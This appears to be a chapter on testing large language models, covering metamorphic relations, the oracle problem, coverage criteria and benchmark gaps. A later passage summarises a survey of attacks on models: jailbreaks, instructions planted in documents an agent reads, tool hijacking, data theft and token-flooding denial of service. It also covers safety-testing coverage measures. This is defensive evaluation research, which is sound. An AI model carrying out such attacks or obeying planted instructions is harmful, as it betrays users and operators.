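Weyuker's range check accepted 0.65, a wrong value, as the sine of 42 degrees. The new check compares that output with the program's output for 138 degrees (180 − 42), which has the same sine, and exposes the mistake if the two differ. But because the sines are equal, a sine program may well first convert 138 degrees to 42. It would then print 0.65 both times and pass.

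### From passed tests to missing oracles

The method's name comes from a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), *Metamorphic Testing*. They started from tests that a program has passed, which testers usually set aside. They proposed assuming that the program still has a fault and building new tests from these to find it.

One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place. The follow-up tests look up its neighbours, 18 and 40, and the program finds neither because it skips an extra number whenever it moves to the upper half.

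In that example, the tester can see the right answer in the list. In another example, the program finds the shortest route through a network, and its answer would be impractical to check directly if the network is large. But if every connection runs both ways, the shortest route from a to b must be as long as the shortest route from b to a. A program that makes a mistake in one direction will often make a different mistake in the other.

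Others had checked numerical programs against mathematical identities before 1998. Segura and colleagues credit the report with extending the idea to any kind of relation, including inequalities. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should not increase the number of results. When they tried this on Google, searching for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and searching for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held.

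A later review, also titled *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), says it soon became clear that the method did not require the source test to have passed, and that it was a way around the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing has a good record on conventional software. One simple relation exposed more than 100 faults in two widely used C compilers. The method also found new faults in three of seven small programs that researchers had been using to study testing for twenty years.

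The general form of a metamorphic relation for a system f and inputs x₁ to xₙ, with n at least 2, is

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

If the inputs satisfy the input relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the output relation Rₒ. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁). The relation must be a necessary property of the function the program should compute, so that a correct program never violates it. A check of a valid relation is therefore complete, in the sense used earlier, but usually not sound.

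### Paraphrasing a question

For a language model, the input relation might be that x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, and the output relation that the two answers are the same. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tried this on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one case, GPT-4 had to judge whether a sentence about a man playing implied that he was performing. It answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to a paraphrase. "Neutral" was right, since he could have been playing at home, but the tester could tell that one answer was wrong without knowing which.

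Smaller changes can have the same effect. *LLMORPH* (2025), by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, describes their testing tool. In one example, GPT-4o was given a short text saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to say, from that text alone, which features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", but changed its answer to "cirque" when the tool added random spaces to the input. Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct because cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. A geologist would object that glaciers carve out cirques. Either way, the test found an error, because the two answers cannot both be right.

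### Half a million tests on three old models

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers for relations worth testing and collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 of them. Most require the answer to stay the same, and the next most common kind requires it to change. The team implemented 36 relations for four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two people or things.

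They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 (a version from November 2023), Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Hermes 2. All three models are old, so the rates below are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The study still shows how well the method performed.

On average, the models violated the relations in 18 percent of tests, with GPT-4 at 14 percent, Llama at 18 and Hermes at 21. The rate varied far more between relations than between models. One relation swaps two people or things in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and requires the opposite answer. The models violated it in 80 percent of tests. Under another, if A implies B and B implies C, the model must not answer that A contradicts C. The models almost never violated this one, but it is a weak test because "neutral" would also pass.

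Cho and colleagues then checked 937 violations by hand (967 according to their results section) and judged about 60 percent to be real faults and the rest to be false alarms. The most common cause of the false alarms was that the transformation had changed the input too much or too little. In one case, a transformation meant to misspell a word turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which the model could not reasonably be expected to recognise.

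Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. If one answer was "unknown" and the other said the same in different words, the software often treated them as different. Two different answers could also both be right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

A relation may be valid for one task and invalid for another. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent". A model that classifies sentences as positive, neutral or negative should give both the same label, but a model that scores sentiment is correct to score the second higher. Zheng and colleagues describe a general tension between relations that are too weak, which miss failures, and relations that are too strong, which raise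 false alarms.

Running the test again does not separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues repeated every violating test nine more times. Of the real faults they had identified by hand, 21 percent recurred in all ten runs, compared with 23 percent of the false alarms. Of the violations caused by a faulty transformation, 46 percent recurred in all ten runs, because each run used the same mangled input.

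In *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), Terragni proposes running the same tests after every change to a model or its instructions and tracking the violation rate. This use tolerates false alarms better because, if they stay roughly constant, a jump in the rate suggests that something has got worse. Testers write the relation once and may then be able to use it for millions of tests.

### Comparison with an answer key

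The datasets came with correct answers for the source inputs, so Cho and colleagues could compare the relations with an ordinary oracle. The shares below are percentages of all tests and add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37 of every 100 tests, and the relation was violated in only 10 of those 37, so nearly three quarters of the wrong source answers went undetected. Some of these misses come from the relationship task, where the answer key accepted only one description even if several were right. But detection was no better on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the model picks one of three labels and answers are trivial to compare. The source answer there was wrong in about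 29 percent of tests, and the relation was violated in about a fifth of these.

In 11 percent of tests, the source answer was right but the relation was violated. Apart from false alarms, these violations revealed mistakes in the answers to follow-up inputs, which the answer key could not catch because it covers only questions someone has labelled. A relation can test any number of new questions without labels.

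### What a violation proves

Suppose that a relation is valid and that the two outputs in a violating pair cannot both be right. At least one of them is then wrong. Suppose also that the tester has N pairs with no output in common and that a share v of the pairs violate the relation. There are 2N outputs, and at least vN of them are wrong, so

share of wrong outputs ≥ vN / 2N = v/2.

The tester gets this lower bound without knowing any correct answers. The share of wrong outputs equals v/2 if each violating pair contains exactly one wrong output and every other pair contains none. It is higher if both outputs are wrong in some pairs, whether or not those pairs violate the relation.

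With the averages from Cho and colleagues, 18 percent of tests were violations and about 60 percent of those were real, which gives 0.18 × 0.6 / 2, or about 5 percent. This is only an illustration, because they used the same source inputs for many relations, so their pairs were not disjoint. If a wrong source answer is paired with 35 correct follow-up answers, all 35 pairs violate the relation even though only one output in 36 is wrong. They also spread the violations they checked evenly across models, tasks and relations, so the 60 percent may not hold for all violations.

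The bound can be far below the actual share of wrong answers. In the task with three labels, the violation rate was 17 percent. Even if every violation had been real and the pairs had been disjoint, the bound would have been 8.5 percent, while 29 percent of the source answers were wrong according to the answer key.

The bound also applies to the source and follow-up inputs taken together. If p₁ is the share of wrong answers to source inputs and p₂ the share for follow-up inputs, all that the violations establish is

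p₁ + p₂ ≥ v.

When the follow-up inputs are full of misspellings, p₂ could account for all of v, and the model might still answer every ordinary request correctly. A tester who cares about ordinary requests should therefore choose transformations that produce them, such as natural paraphrasing.

A violation also doesn't show that the transformation caused the error. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 90 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, at random and regardless of wording. Two of its answers will differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who paraphrased the question between the two answers might conclude that the model is sensitive to wording, when it is just unreliable. To tell the two apart, the tester also has to repeat the original question and see how often those answers differ. Zheng and colleagues note that existing studies often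 run each test once or only a few times.

Larger groups of inputs can give a stronger bound on the number of wrong answers. If ten paraphrases of a question share one right answer and the model's answers split six to four, at least four are wrong. If the answers split evenly among five different ones, at least eight are wrong.

Checking relations between outputs assumes that two conflicting outputs can't both be acceptable, which is often false for open-ended requests. Suppose the model recommends a family meeting to the user whose brother won't repay their mother, then recommends a private talk with him when the user rewords the question. Both replies may be good advice. The relation "same question, same advice" is not valid here, so a violation doesn't show whether either reply is good.

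Sometimes consistency is itself a requirement. If the model recommends forgiveness when the brother has an English name and legal action when he has an Arabic one, each reply might be defensible alone, but treating the two families differently is not. Zheng and colleagues describe many tests of this kind. In one study of systems that look up documents before answering, small demographic changes led to violations of as many as a third of the relations. Such a violation is a real fault in the pair of replies, but not necessarily in either reply, so the v/2 bound does not apply.

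### Consistently wrong

A model that answers "neutral" to everything passes every paraphrase test, whatever the right answers are. Adding a relation that requires the answer to change, for example when a sentence is negated, would expose this model. But a set of relations can rule out many wrong systems without ruling out all of them.

For example, a sine program that computes 2 sin x by mistake still satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, because doubling both sides leaves them equal. The tester could catch this error by adding the relation sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, since the doubled values would give 4. But a program that computes sin 5x by mistake satisfies both relations for every x, so no number of random tests of these relations will expose it. The tester can expose it by checking one known value, since for an input of 42 degrees the program prints −0.5, the sine of 210 degrees, instead of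 0.669.

Language models have a similar weakness. Several methods in the survey look for invented facts by rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes, on the theory that a model's answers vary more when it is making things up. Zheng and colleagues point out that these methods miss "consistent hallucinations", in which the model repeats the same false claim however the question is worded. Checking the logical relations between answers doesn't help if the false claims are consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives the wrong year for a treaty can also give a matching wrong number of years between the treaty and the next war.

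High consistency can even be a sign of failure. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models imitate people answering surveys. On one set of questions about values, people gave the same answer to different wordings about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. Those eight models passed the paraphrase test but imitated people poorly, because they were more consistent than people are.

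### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

One subtraction is enough to compare two sines, but comparing two paragraphs of advice requires a judgement about meaning. The oracle problem then returns in a new form, because someone or something has to decide whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

Cho and colleagues used a small language model that converts each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. They treated two answers as equivalent if the score was above 0.8 and as different if it was below 0.4. They chose these cut-offs using trial results, where they kept 75 percent of the real violations and accepted missing the rest to reduce false alarms. Terragni remarks that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle".

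A stronger language model would probably avoid the cruder mistakes, such as failing to see that "unknown" and "the text does not say" are equivalent, but it would introduce the errors of model judges. Long replies are also harder to compare than short ones. Two replies about the brother could agree in nine sentences out of ten and differ only on whether to invite him to the wedding. A general similarity score would be high, though that difference may be the one thing the user cares about.

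The tester can narrow the comparison by extracting one short fact from each reply, such as who owes money to whom. Two replies that disagree about this can't both be right, so the relation is valid again and the comparison is easy. But the test now covers only that fact, so it would miss terrible advice in a reply that gets the debt right.

Outputs are also easier to compare when they do something the tester can observe. If a model writes two programs from two wordings of one request, the tester can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, even if the code differs. The survey describes several systems that do this. The tester can still try only a finite set of inputs, but nobody has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

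### Conversations, retrieval and agents

Of the 93 studies that Zheng and colleagues reviewed, 70 use metamorphic testing on language models or systems built from them, 34 use language models to help with the testing, and some do both. Early work mostly transformed a single question, while more recent work transforms whole conversations, documents or tasks.

For conversations, a tool called Mortar shuffles, removes or duplicates rounds of dialogue. Some of these changes preserve the context that a later question depends on, so the answer should stay the same. Others alter that context. Mortar compares the answers without a model judge. Another tool, Sensei, simulates a user with a given profile and lets the tester write relations that span several turns.

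Systems that retrieve documents before answering can fail in the search or in the answer, and different relations test the two parts. MeTMaP tests the search with groups of three sentences, in which one sentence should match the one with the same meaning rather than the one with similar wording. It found that the databases behind such systems often match the sentence with similar wording instead. MetaRAG tests the answer by breaking it into single claims and rewriting each one, once with synonyms and once with antonyms. If the retrieved documents support the original claim, they should also support the synonym version and contradict the antonym version. MetaRAG transforms the system's output instead of its input, and the documents provide an outside standard that a paraphrase test lacks. A false claim can still pass if the documents are wrong.

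For agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight, the wording of the output hardly matters. ReliabilityBench instead compares the state of the world after the task, so two differently worded requests for the same flight should end with the same booking. This is a much better comparison than a similarity score, but it works only for tasks with a well-defined result. AgentAssay deals with random variation by allowing a third verdict, "inconclusive", when the runs do not justify a pass or a fail. A third study checks for waste. If a household robot finds a more efficient way to do its task after a small change to the room, its original plan may have been inefficient even though it succeeded.

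Somebody also has to come up with the relations. Language models can now propose them from manuals, source code or regulations, and in some studies they found valid relations that human testers had overlooked. But they also propose plausible relations that are wrong, and Zheng and colleagues warn that testers could end up with plenty of relations but too few valid ones. A violation shows that an output is wrong only if the relation is valid, so an expert still has to check each relation, though one check can cover all the tests that use it.

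### Sixteen right answers in a row

A model that answers correctly 97 percent of the time may still fail when someone asks again or changes a detail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how often this happens with current models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

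Each of 18 models answered every question six times. For a question that a model answered correctly c times out of six, Kelly and colleagues calculated the probability that four answers drawn from the six are all correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six correct answers the result is 1, but with five it is only 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the probability that all sixteen answers are correct.

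The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires all sixteen answers to be right, they averaged 86 percent, from 80.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is inevitable on such a measure. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2 percent of answers wrong. If those errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have got all sixteen right only about 70 percent of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions.

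That concentration limits what can be learned by repeating questions. GPT-6.2 Astra would get about 2.1 percent of questions wrong on all four tries, and these questions account for nearly all of its errors. Asking it again would therefore hardly ever have turned a failure into a success. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

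Variants revealed more. Among the top twelve models, in 61 to 85 percent of the families where a model made any error, it made errors on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Asking a different model would have been a poor check on that variant, and asking the same model a related question would have been better.

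Kelly and colleagues did have an answer key, however, and a variant's correct answer could differ from the original's. Without the key, a tester would have needed to know how each change should affect the answer. The benchmark also includes only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86 percent is not an estimate of reliability in everyday use. People make mistakes on these "easy" questions too. Individual human raters, working without tools, got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Nobody tested whether people could get sixteen right in a row.

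None of the top eleven models failed an entire family, so errors that persist through every variation were not a problem for them on these questions. But about three quarters of the wrong answers in the study were mistakes in reading an image, such as a miscount, and a model that miscounts one picture may well count the next one correctly. A model that has learned a fact wrong, such as the year of a treaty, will probably repeat the error however the question is worded, and a tester needs to know the right answer to notice.

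## Can a test set cover the inputs of an open-ended model?

Even a tester who could recognise every wrong answer would have to decide which questions to ask. The input space, the set of all inputs a system can receive, is far too large to try in full. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or 10⁵. The number of possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens is then

(10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

A typical language model can receive more distinct twenty-token prompts than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). Most of these prompts are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish still leaves too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and running a million of them per second would take about three million years. Real prompts can also be much longer, since twenty tokens is only about a sentence and users paste in whole contracts.

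To cover the inputs of an open-ended model, a tester has to divide them into classes and try some members of each. A coverage criterion lists what a test set must exercise, so that the tester can report the share it has exercised. For ordinary software the list may contain the lines of the program, and for a language model it may contain topics, languages or types of attack. The usefulness of this percentage depends on how much testing one member of a class reveals about the others.

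### The uniformity hypothesis

Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, argues that nobody can evaluate a test set on its own. A tester also needs an oracle O and some hypotheses H about the program, and together with the test set T these should satisfy

H + success of T according to O ⇔ correctness.

At one extreme, H is the assumption that the program is correct, and T can be empty. At the other, H is very weak, and T has to contain every possible input. Practical testing lies in between, and stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests.

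The uniformity hypothesis, which Gilles Bernot also set out in a 1991 paper with Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre, allows one test per class. For a class C and a required property φ, it is the assumption that

if φ holds for some v₀ in C, then φ holds for every v in C.

Bernot applies it to a program that inserts a number into a list. If the list already has three numbers, the four numbers involved can be in 24 different orders of size. The tester treats each order as a class and tries one example of each. This is reasonable because such a program should only compare the numbers, and every example with the same order gives the same comparison results. But if the program mishandles numbers above 32,767, inserting 40,000 may fail where inserting 4 succeeds.

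Bernot concedes that the hypothesis is strong and may seem unreasonable. He argues that testers who try one input per class already rely on it, so they should do so openly. If the hypothesis is false for the program being tested, passing the tests doesn't imply that the program is correct.

Testers have much less reason to assume that a language model will treat all inputs in the same class alike. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" leaves the model's answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" flips it. Most testers would put both changes in one class, such as "typing error of one letter".

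Much narrower classes are not uniform either. When a leading model made a mistake in one of Kelly and colleagues' families of four related questions, it usually got only one of the four wrong. A tester who tried one random question from a family with a single wrong answer would have missed the problem three times out of four.

The uniformity hypothesis is more plausible for failures than for successes. If a model never learned Georgian, nearly every request in Georgian will fail, and one test is enough to find that out. But a good answer to one request in Georgian doesn't show that the next answer will be good. The hypothesis is also plausible for the ordinary code around a model. If a filter is supposed to reject every message longer than 10,000 characters, trying one long message shows almost as much as trying a thousand.

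For the model itself, a tester could make the weaker assumption that it fails at a similar rate on all inputs in a class. Passing on one input is then very little evidence, so the tester needs many examples from each class.

### Covering pairs of attributes

One way to define classes is to list attributes of a request and the values each can take. For the request about the unpaid loan, the attributes might be who owes the money, the language and the length. With two values each, they have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

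| Test | Who owes the money | Language | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brother | English | Short |
| 2 | Brother | Spanish | Long |
| 3 | Friend | English | Long |
| 4 | Friend | Spanish | Short |

Any two columns of the table contain all four possible pairs. If the model fails whenever a request is both long and in Spanish, test 2 will reveal the failure. None of the four tests will reveal a failure that occurs only on long requests in Spanish about a friend.

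The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes and 16 pairs of values for each choice, so there are only 720 pairs to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. With random values, 100 tests would miss about one pair on average.

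Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did much to develop this method, known as combinatorial testing. A 2004 study of failure reports from several kinds of software, by Kuhn and two colleagues, supports it. They found that one or two attributes were enough to trigger most failures and that none required more than six. Testers can cover larger combinations too, but they need many more tests. With four values per attribute, covering all triples takes at least 64 tests, and all combinations of six at least 4,096.

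It is less clear that language model failures depend on so few attributes. The "medicwne" failure required a particular wrong letter in a particular word of a particular question, and a tester would be unlikely to think of listing any of these.

More seriously, the percentage measures coverage of only the attributes on the list. Suppose a tester covers all 720 pairs but never thinks of pasted documents, so no test includes, say, a letter from the brother. Adding "pasted document" as an eleventh attribute with four values, one of them "none", raises the number of pairs to 880. The old tests cover 760 of these, because they combine "none" with each of the 40 old values. Their coverage drops from 100 to 86 percent, although neither the tests nor the model has changed. An open-ended model accepts requests with any number of further attributes, so the tester can repeat this indefinitely.

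Ordinary software offers a partial check on the list of attributes. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020), in *Input Space Coverage Matters*, point out that input coverage is related to structural coverage, such as the share of the code that the tests execute. If tests that cover every pair of values leave part of the code unexecuted, the list is probably missing something. They also warn that even full structural coverage may miss faults that only rare inputs trigger, so testers need both measures. A language model doesn't provide this check, because any single prompt executes nearly all of its code.

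### Code coverage and faults

Even without the uniformity hypothesis, coverage would be useful if test sets with higher coverage found more faults. Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes tested this for conventional software in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by drawing random subsets of each program's existing tests. For each suite, they measured how much of the code it executed and how many artificial faults it detected.

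Suites with higher coverage detected more faults, but larger suites both execute more code and have more chances to detect a fault. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detected faults was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage did not predict detection any better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps identify under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target for quality.

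A test can execute a faulty line without detecting the fault. In the example from Staats and colleagues, all 100 one-step tests execute the faulty line, but none exposes the fault if the oracle checks only the output.

### Neuron coverage

Although a neural network runs the same code for every input, its neurons respond differently. A neuron is a unit that computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) used this in *DeepXplore* to define a counterpart of code coverage:

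neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold) / (all neurons).

DeepXplore altered inputs to raise neuron coverage and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree, so the networks acted as pseudo-oracles for each other. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including some that steered cars using road images. Because it pursued both goals at once, these results don't show how much the coverage contributed.

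Several groups then examined coverage separately. Li and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, used natural inputs and found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in it. Dong and colleagues (2019) compared 100 networks and found limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test sets designed to increase coverage. The sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, and their inputs looked less natural.

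These studies mostly concerned networks that classify images. Ren and colleagues applied seven coverage measures to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and altered letters or words in them to make two more sets, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it misclassified.

Adding the misclassified texts to the originals usually raised coverage, sometimes by a lot. On a measure that counts neurons pushed outside the range seen in training, coverage for Llama-2 rose from 45 to 68 percent with one type of alteration. But adding the harmless texts raised coverage almost as much, with an average difference of only about 0.3 percentage points across the measures and model types. A tester who saw coverage rise would learn that the new texts were different, but hardly anything about whether the model failed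 on them.

The measures did much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 varied texts with two sets made by repeatedly altering a small number of texts. Coverage ranked the three sets correctly by diversity in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. In 30 of 33 comparisons, it also reflected how well a set represented different categories.

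Coverage also helped somewhat in finding failures. Ren and colleagues made random changes to 1,000 texts to generate 10,000 variants, and the model failed on 1,589 of them. They then repeated the search, but kept the variants that raised coverage and altered those further. They found 1,604 failures using simple neuron coverage as the guide. Using three measures combined, they found 2,045, which was 29 percent more than with random changes alone. This gain came from searching near known texts and doesn't show that the search reached most kinds of failure.

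The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. The same 5,000 texts covered 97 percent of Llama-2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 37 percent at 0.75. Neither number measures how thorough the test set is, so coverage is more useful for comparing two test sets than for judging one.

In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that most neurons are irrelevant to whatever a tester is looking for. Their own measure is for safety testing, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. They recorded a model's internal activations on 100 harmful prompts and extracted the 64 main directions in which these varied. In the simplest version of the measure, a test set covers a direction if at least one of its prompts produces a large enough activation along it.

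The six measures that Wei and colleagues propose worked better than counting neurons. Harmless prompts contribute nothing to a test of refusals, but adding them to a set of harmful prompts raised neuron-level coverage by about 22 percent on one benchmark and 43 percent on another. On the first benchmark, adding them raised the average of the six measures by only 0.8 percent. Adding successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, raised that average by 7.7 percent, while adding the same number of ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 5.8 percent. The average therefore distinguishes harmful prompts from irrelevant ones much better than it distinguishes successful attacks from ordinary harmful prompts.

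The 64 directions come from 100 prompts that the tester selected. If the prompts include nothing about financial fraud, there may be no direction for it, and a test set without fraud prompts could still reach full coverage. The problem of the forgotten attribute therefore remains. All three models in these experiments were also small and old, with about 7 billion parameters each.

### Random tests or one test per class?

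Dividing inputs into classes takes work, and a tester could simply pick inputs at random instead. Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos compared the two approaches in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984). Suppose class i contains a share pᵢ of the inputs and has a failure rate θᵢ, so the overall failure rate is θ = Σpᵢθᵢ. The chance that n random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

If the tester instead runs nᵢ random tests within each class i, the chance is

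1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ.

Duran and Ntafos simulated many sets of failure rates and found that random testing was often nearly as good as testing by class. Because random tests can take less work to produce, they could be the better choice. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor varied the assumptions and again found little advantage in dividing the inputs, unless the division isolated small classes in which failures were likely.

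An example with 100 classes of equal size and 100 tests shows why:

| Where the failures are | Overall failure rate | Chance of finding one with 100 random tests | Chance with one test per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class always fails | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| One class fails half the time | 0.5% | 39% | 50% |
| One class fails one time in ten | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Every class fails one time in a hundred | 1% | 63% | 63% |

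One test per class is far better than random testing when every input in a class fails, as with the model that never learned Georgian. If the worst class fails only one time in ten, the advantage almost disappears, and six extra random tests would make up the difference.

Testing by class can also be much worse. Suppose one class contains 90 percent of the inputs and fails one time in ten, while nine small classes share the rest and never fail. One test in each of the ten classes has a 10 percent chance of finding a failure, but ten random tests have a 61 percent chance. The tester can avoid this by giving each class a number of tests in proportion to its size, nᵢ = npᵢ. Testing by class is then never worse than random testing, because a weighted geometric mean cannot exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean:

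∏(1 − θᵢ)^pᵢ ≤ Σpᵢ(1 − θᵢ) = 1 − θ.

A tester can set these proportions using the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Random testing of an open-ended model needs something similar, because nearly all random strings of tokens are gibberish, so the tester has to draw from a collection of realistic requests.

Proportional testing can miss a rare class that matters a lot. If one request in a million asks for help with a particular poison, 100,000 random requests have less than a 10 percent chance of including one. A tester who has thought of the class can write some of these requests directly. The argument for coverage is therefore strongest for classes that the tester has reason to worry about, because failures there are likely or would be serious.

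### Gaps in attack benchmarks

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) looked for classes of attack missing from tests of language models. They collected attacks from 932 papers, sorted them into 507 types and arranged the types in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's aims: getting around safety training, hijacking the system's tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. The six columns are techniques, such as persuading the model, disguising the request or planting instructions in a document that the model will read.

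The three main benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. HarmBench, which tests whether a model can be made to produce harmful content, covers four cells in the first row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which plant instructions in material that an agent reads, cover the same two cells in other rows. Three further benchmarks add no cells.

None of the six covers attacks that disrupt a service, such as a published attack that makes a model generate 46 times as many tokens as normal, which can be expensive. They also don't cover attacks that manipulate a model's internal workings. One such attack succeeded 96 percent of the time on a set of harmful requests, compared with 69 percent on the same set for a well-known attack that HarmBench includes.

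The 25 percent figure gives every cell the same weight. Weighting each cell by its number of attack types raises the three benchmarks' coverage to about 80 percent. Iyer and colleagues prefer equal weights because the number of types in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it, not how dangerous the attacks are. That objection is fair, but a cell with one attack type is not obviously as important as a cell with 125. Neither percentage measures how much of the danger the benchmarks cover.

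Five of the grid's 24 cells contain none of the 507 attack types, yet InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test one of these five, stealing information through planted instructions. The boundaries between cells are also uncertain. A language model assigned most of the attacks to types, and when Iyer and colleagues had a second model reclassify 200 of them, it chose the same cell 80.5 percent of the time.

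None of this affects the main finding much. The second model agreed on the attacker's aim 94.5 percent of the time, and the researchers read the benchmarks' documentation themselves to see what each one tests. A row with no tests is a clear gap under any weighting, and people can now write tests for it.

### How many different things do benchmarks measure?

A long list of benchmarks can also look more comprehensive than it is. If every model that does well on one benchmark does well on another, the second adds little information. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, estimates how many independent things a set of k benchmarks measures. With rᵢⱼ as the correlation between the models' scores on benchmarks i and j, the estimate can be written as

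d = k² / Σrᵢⱼ²,

where the sum runs over all i and j and includes each benchmark's correlation of 1 with itself. If the benchmarks are unrelated, d equals k, and if they are perfectly correlated, d is 1. Twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 between every two of them give 144/45, or 3.2.

Wang calculated d for the better half of the models on three leaderboards. It was 2.9 for a set of six benchmarks, 4.8 for a set of twelve and 4.7 for a set of seven. For a more varied collection of 31 benchmarks, it was 7.1 for all models and 5.7 for the better half. Wang also found that seven well-chosen benchmarks from the set of twelve provided 90 percent of its coverage, so testers could drop the other five with little loss of coverage and test something new instead.

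Wang adds a geometric theory of what such a set can miss. Treating each benchmark as a measurement of a model's abilities from one direction, Wang shows that m benchmarks may fail to reveal differences between models of a size that shrinks only in proportion to

m^(−1/(d − 1)).

Halving the largest difference that could stay hidden therefore requires 2^(d − 1) times as many benchmarks, or 16 times as many if d is 5. This applies only to abilities that the benchmarks measure at least indirectly. Differences in other abilities can be any size, and adding more questions to the same benchmarks will not reveal them.

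In a more direct test, Wang randomly divided the twelve benchmarks into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92 percent of the divisions, a different model came first in each group. This is good evidence that which model ranks best depends on the choice of benchmarks. It is weaker evidence of a blind spot, because the top scores among the 148 models were so close that small differences were enough to change the winner.

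A low d could also arise simply because models good at one thing tend to be good at others. The correlations come from the models on the leaderboard and may not hold for the next model. For a model trained only on mathematics, the mathematics score would predict other abilities much less well. Wang's estimate uses only existing scores, so it can show that two benchmarks overlap but cannot identify an ability that no benchmark measures.

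### Choosing tests from a model's internal states

Coverage criteria usually treat all untested inputs alike, but a tester with a limited budget for expert labels would rather try the inputs most likely to make the model fail. In *Clotho*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to find these inputs before the model produces any output. Their method uses the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network's layers.

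The tester starts with about ten inputs that the model handles correctly. Clotho fits a statistical model, a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, to the internal states for these inputs. It then selects further inputs for labelling in batches of ten. Half are inputs that could belong to several clusters, and half are as far as possible from everything labelled so far. After each batch, Clotho fits the clusters again, using only inputs that passed. Finally it gives every remaining input x a score of

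−log p(h(x)),

where h(x) is the internal state and p its probability density under the fitted clusters. A high score means that x looks unlike the inputs that the model gets right.

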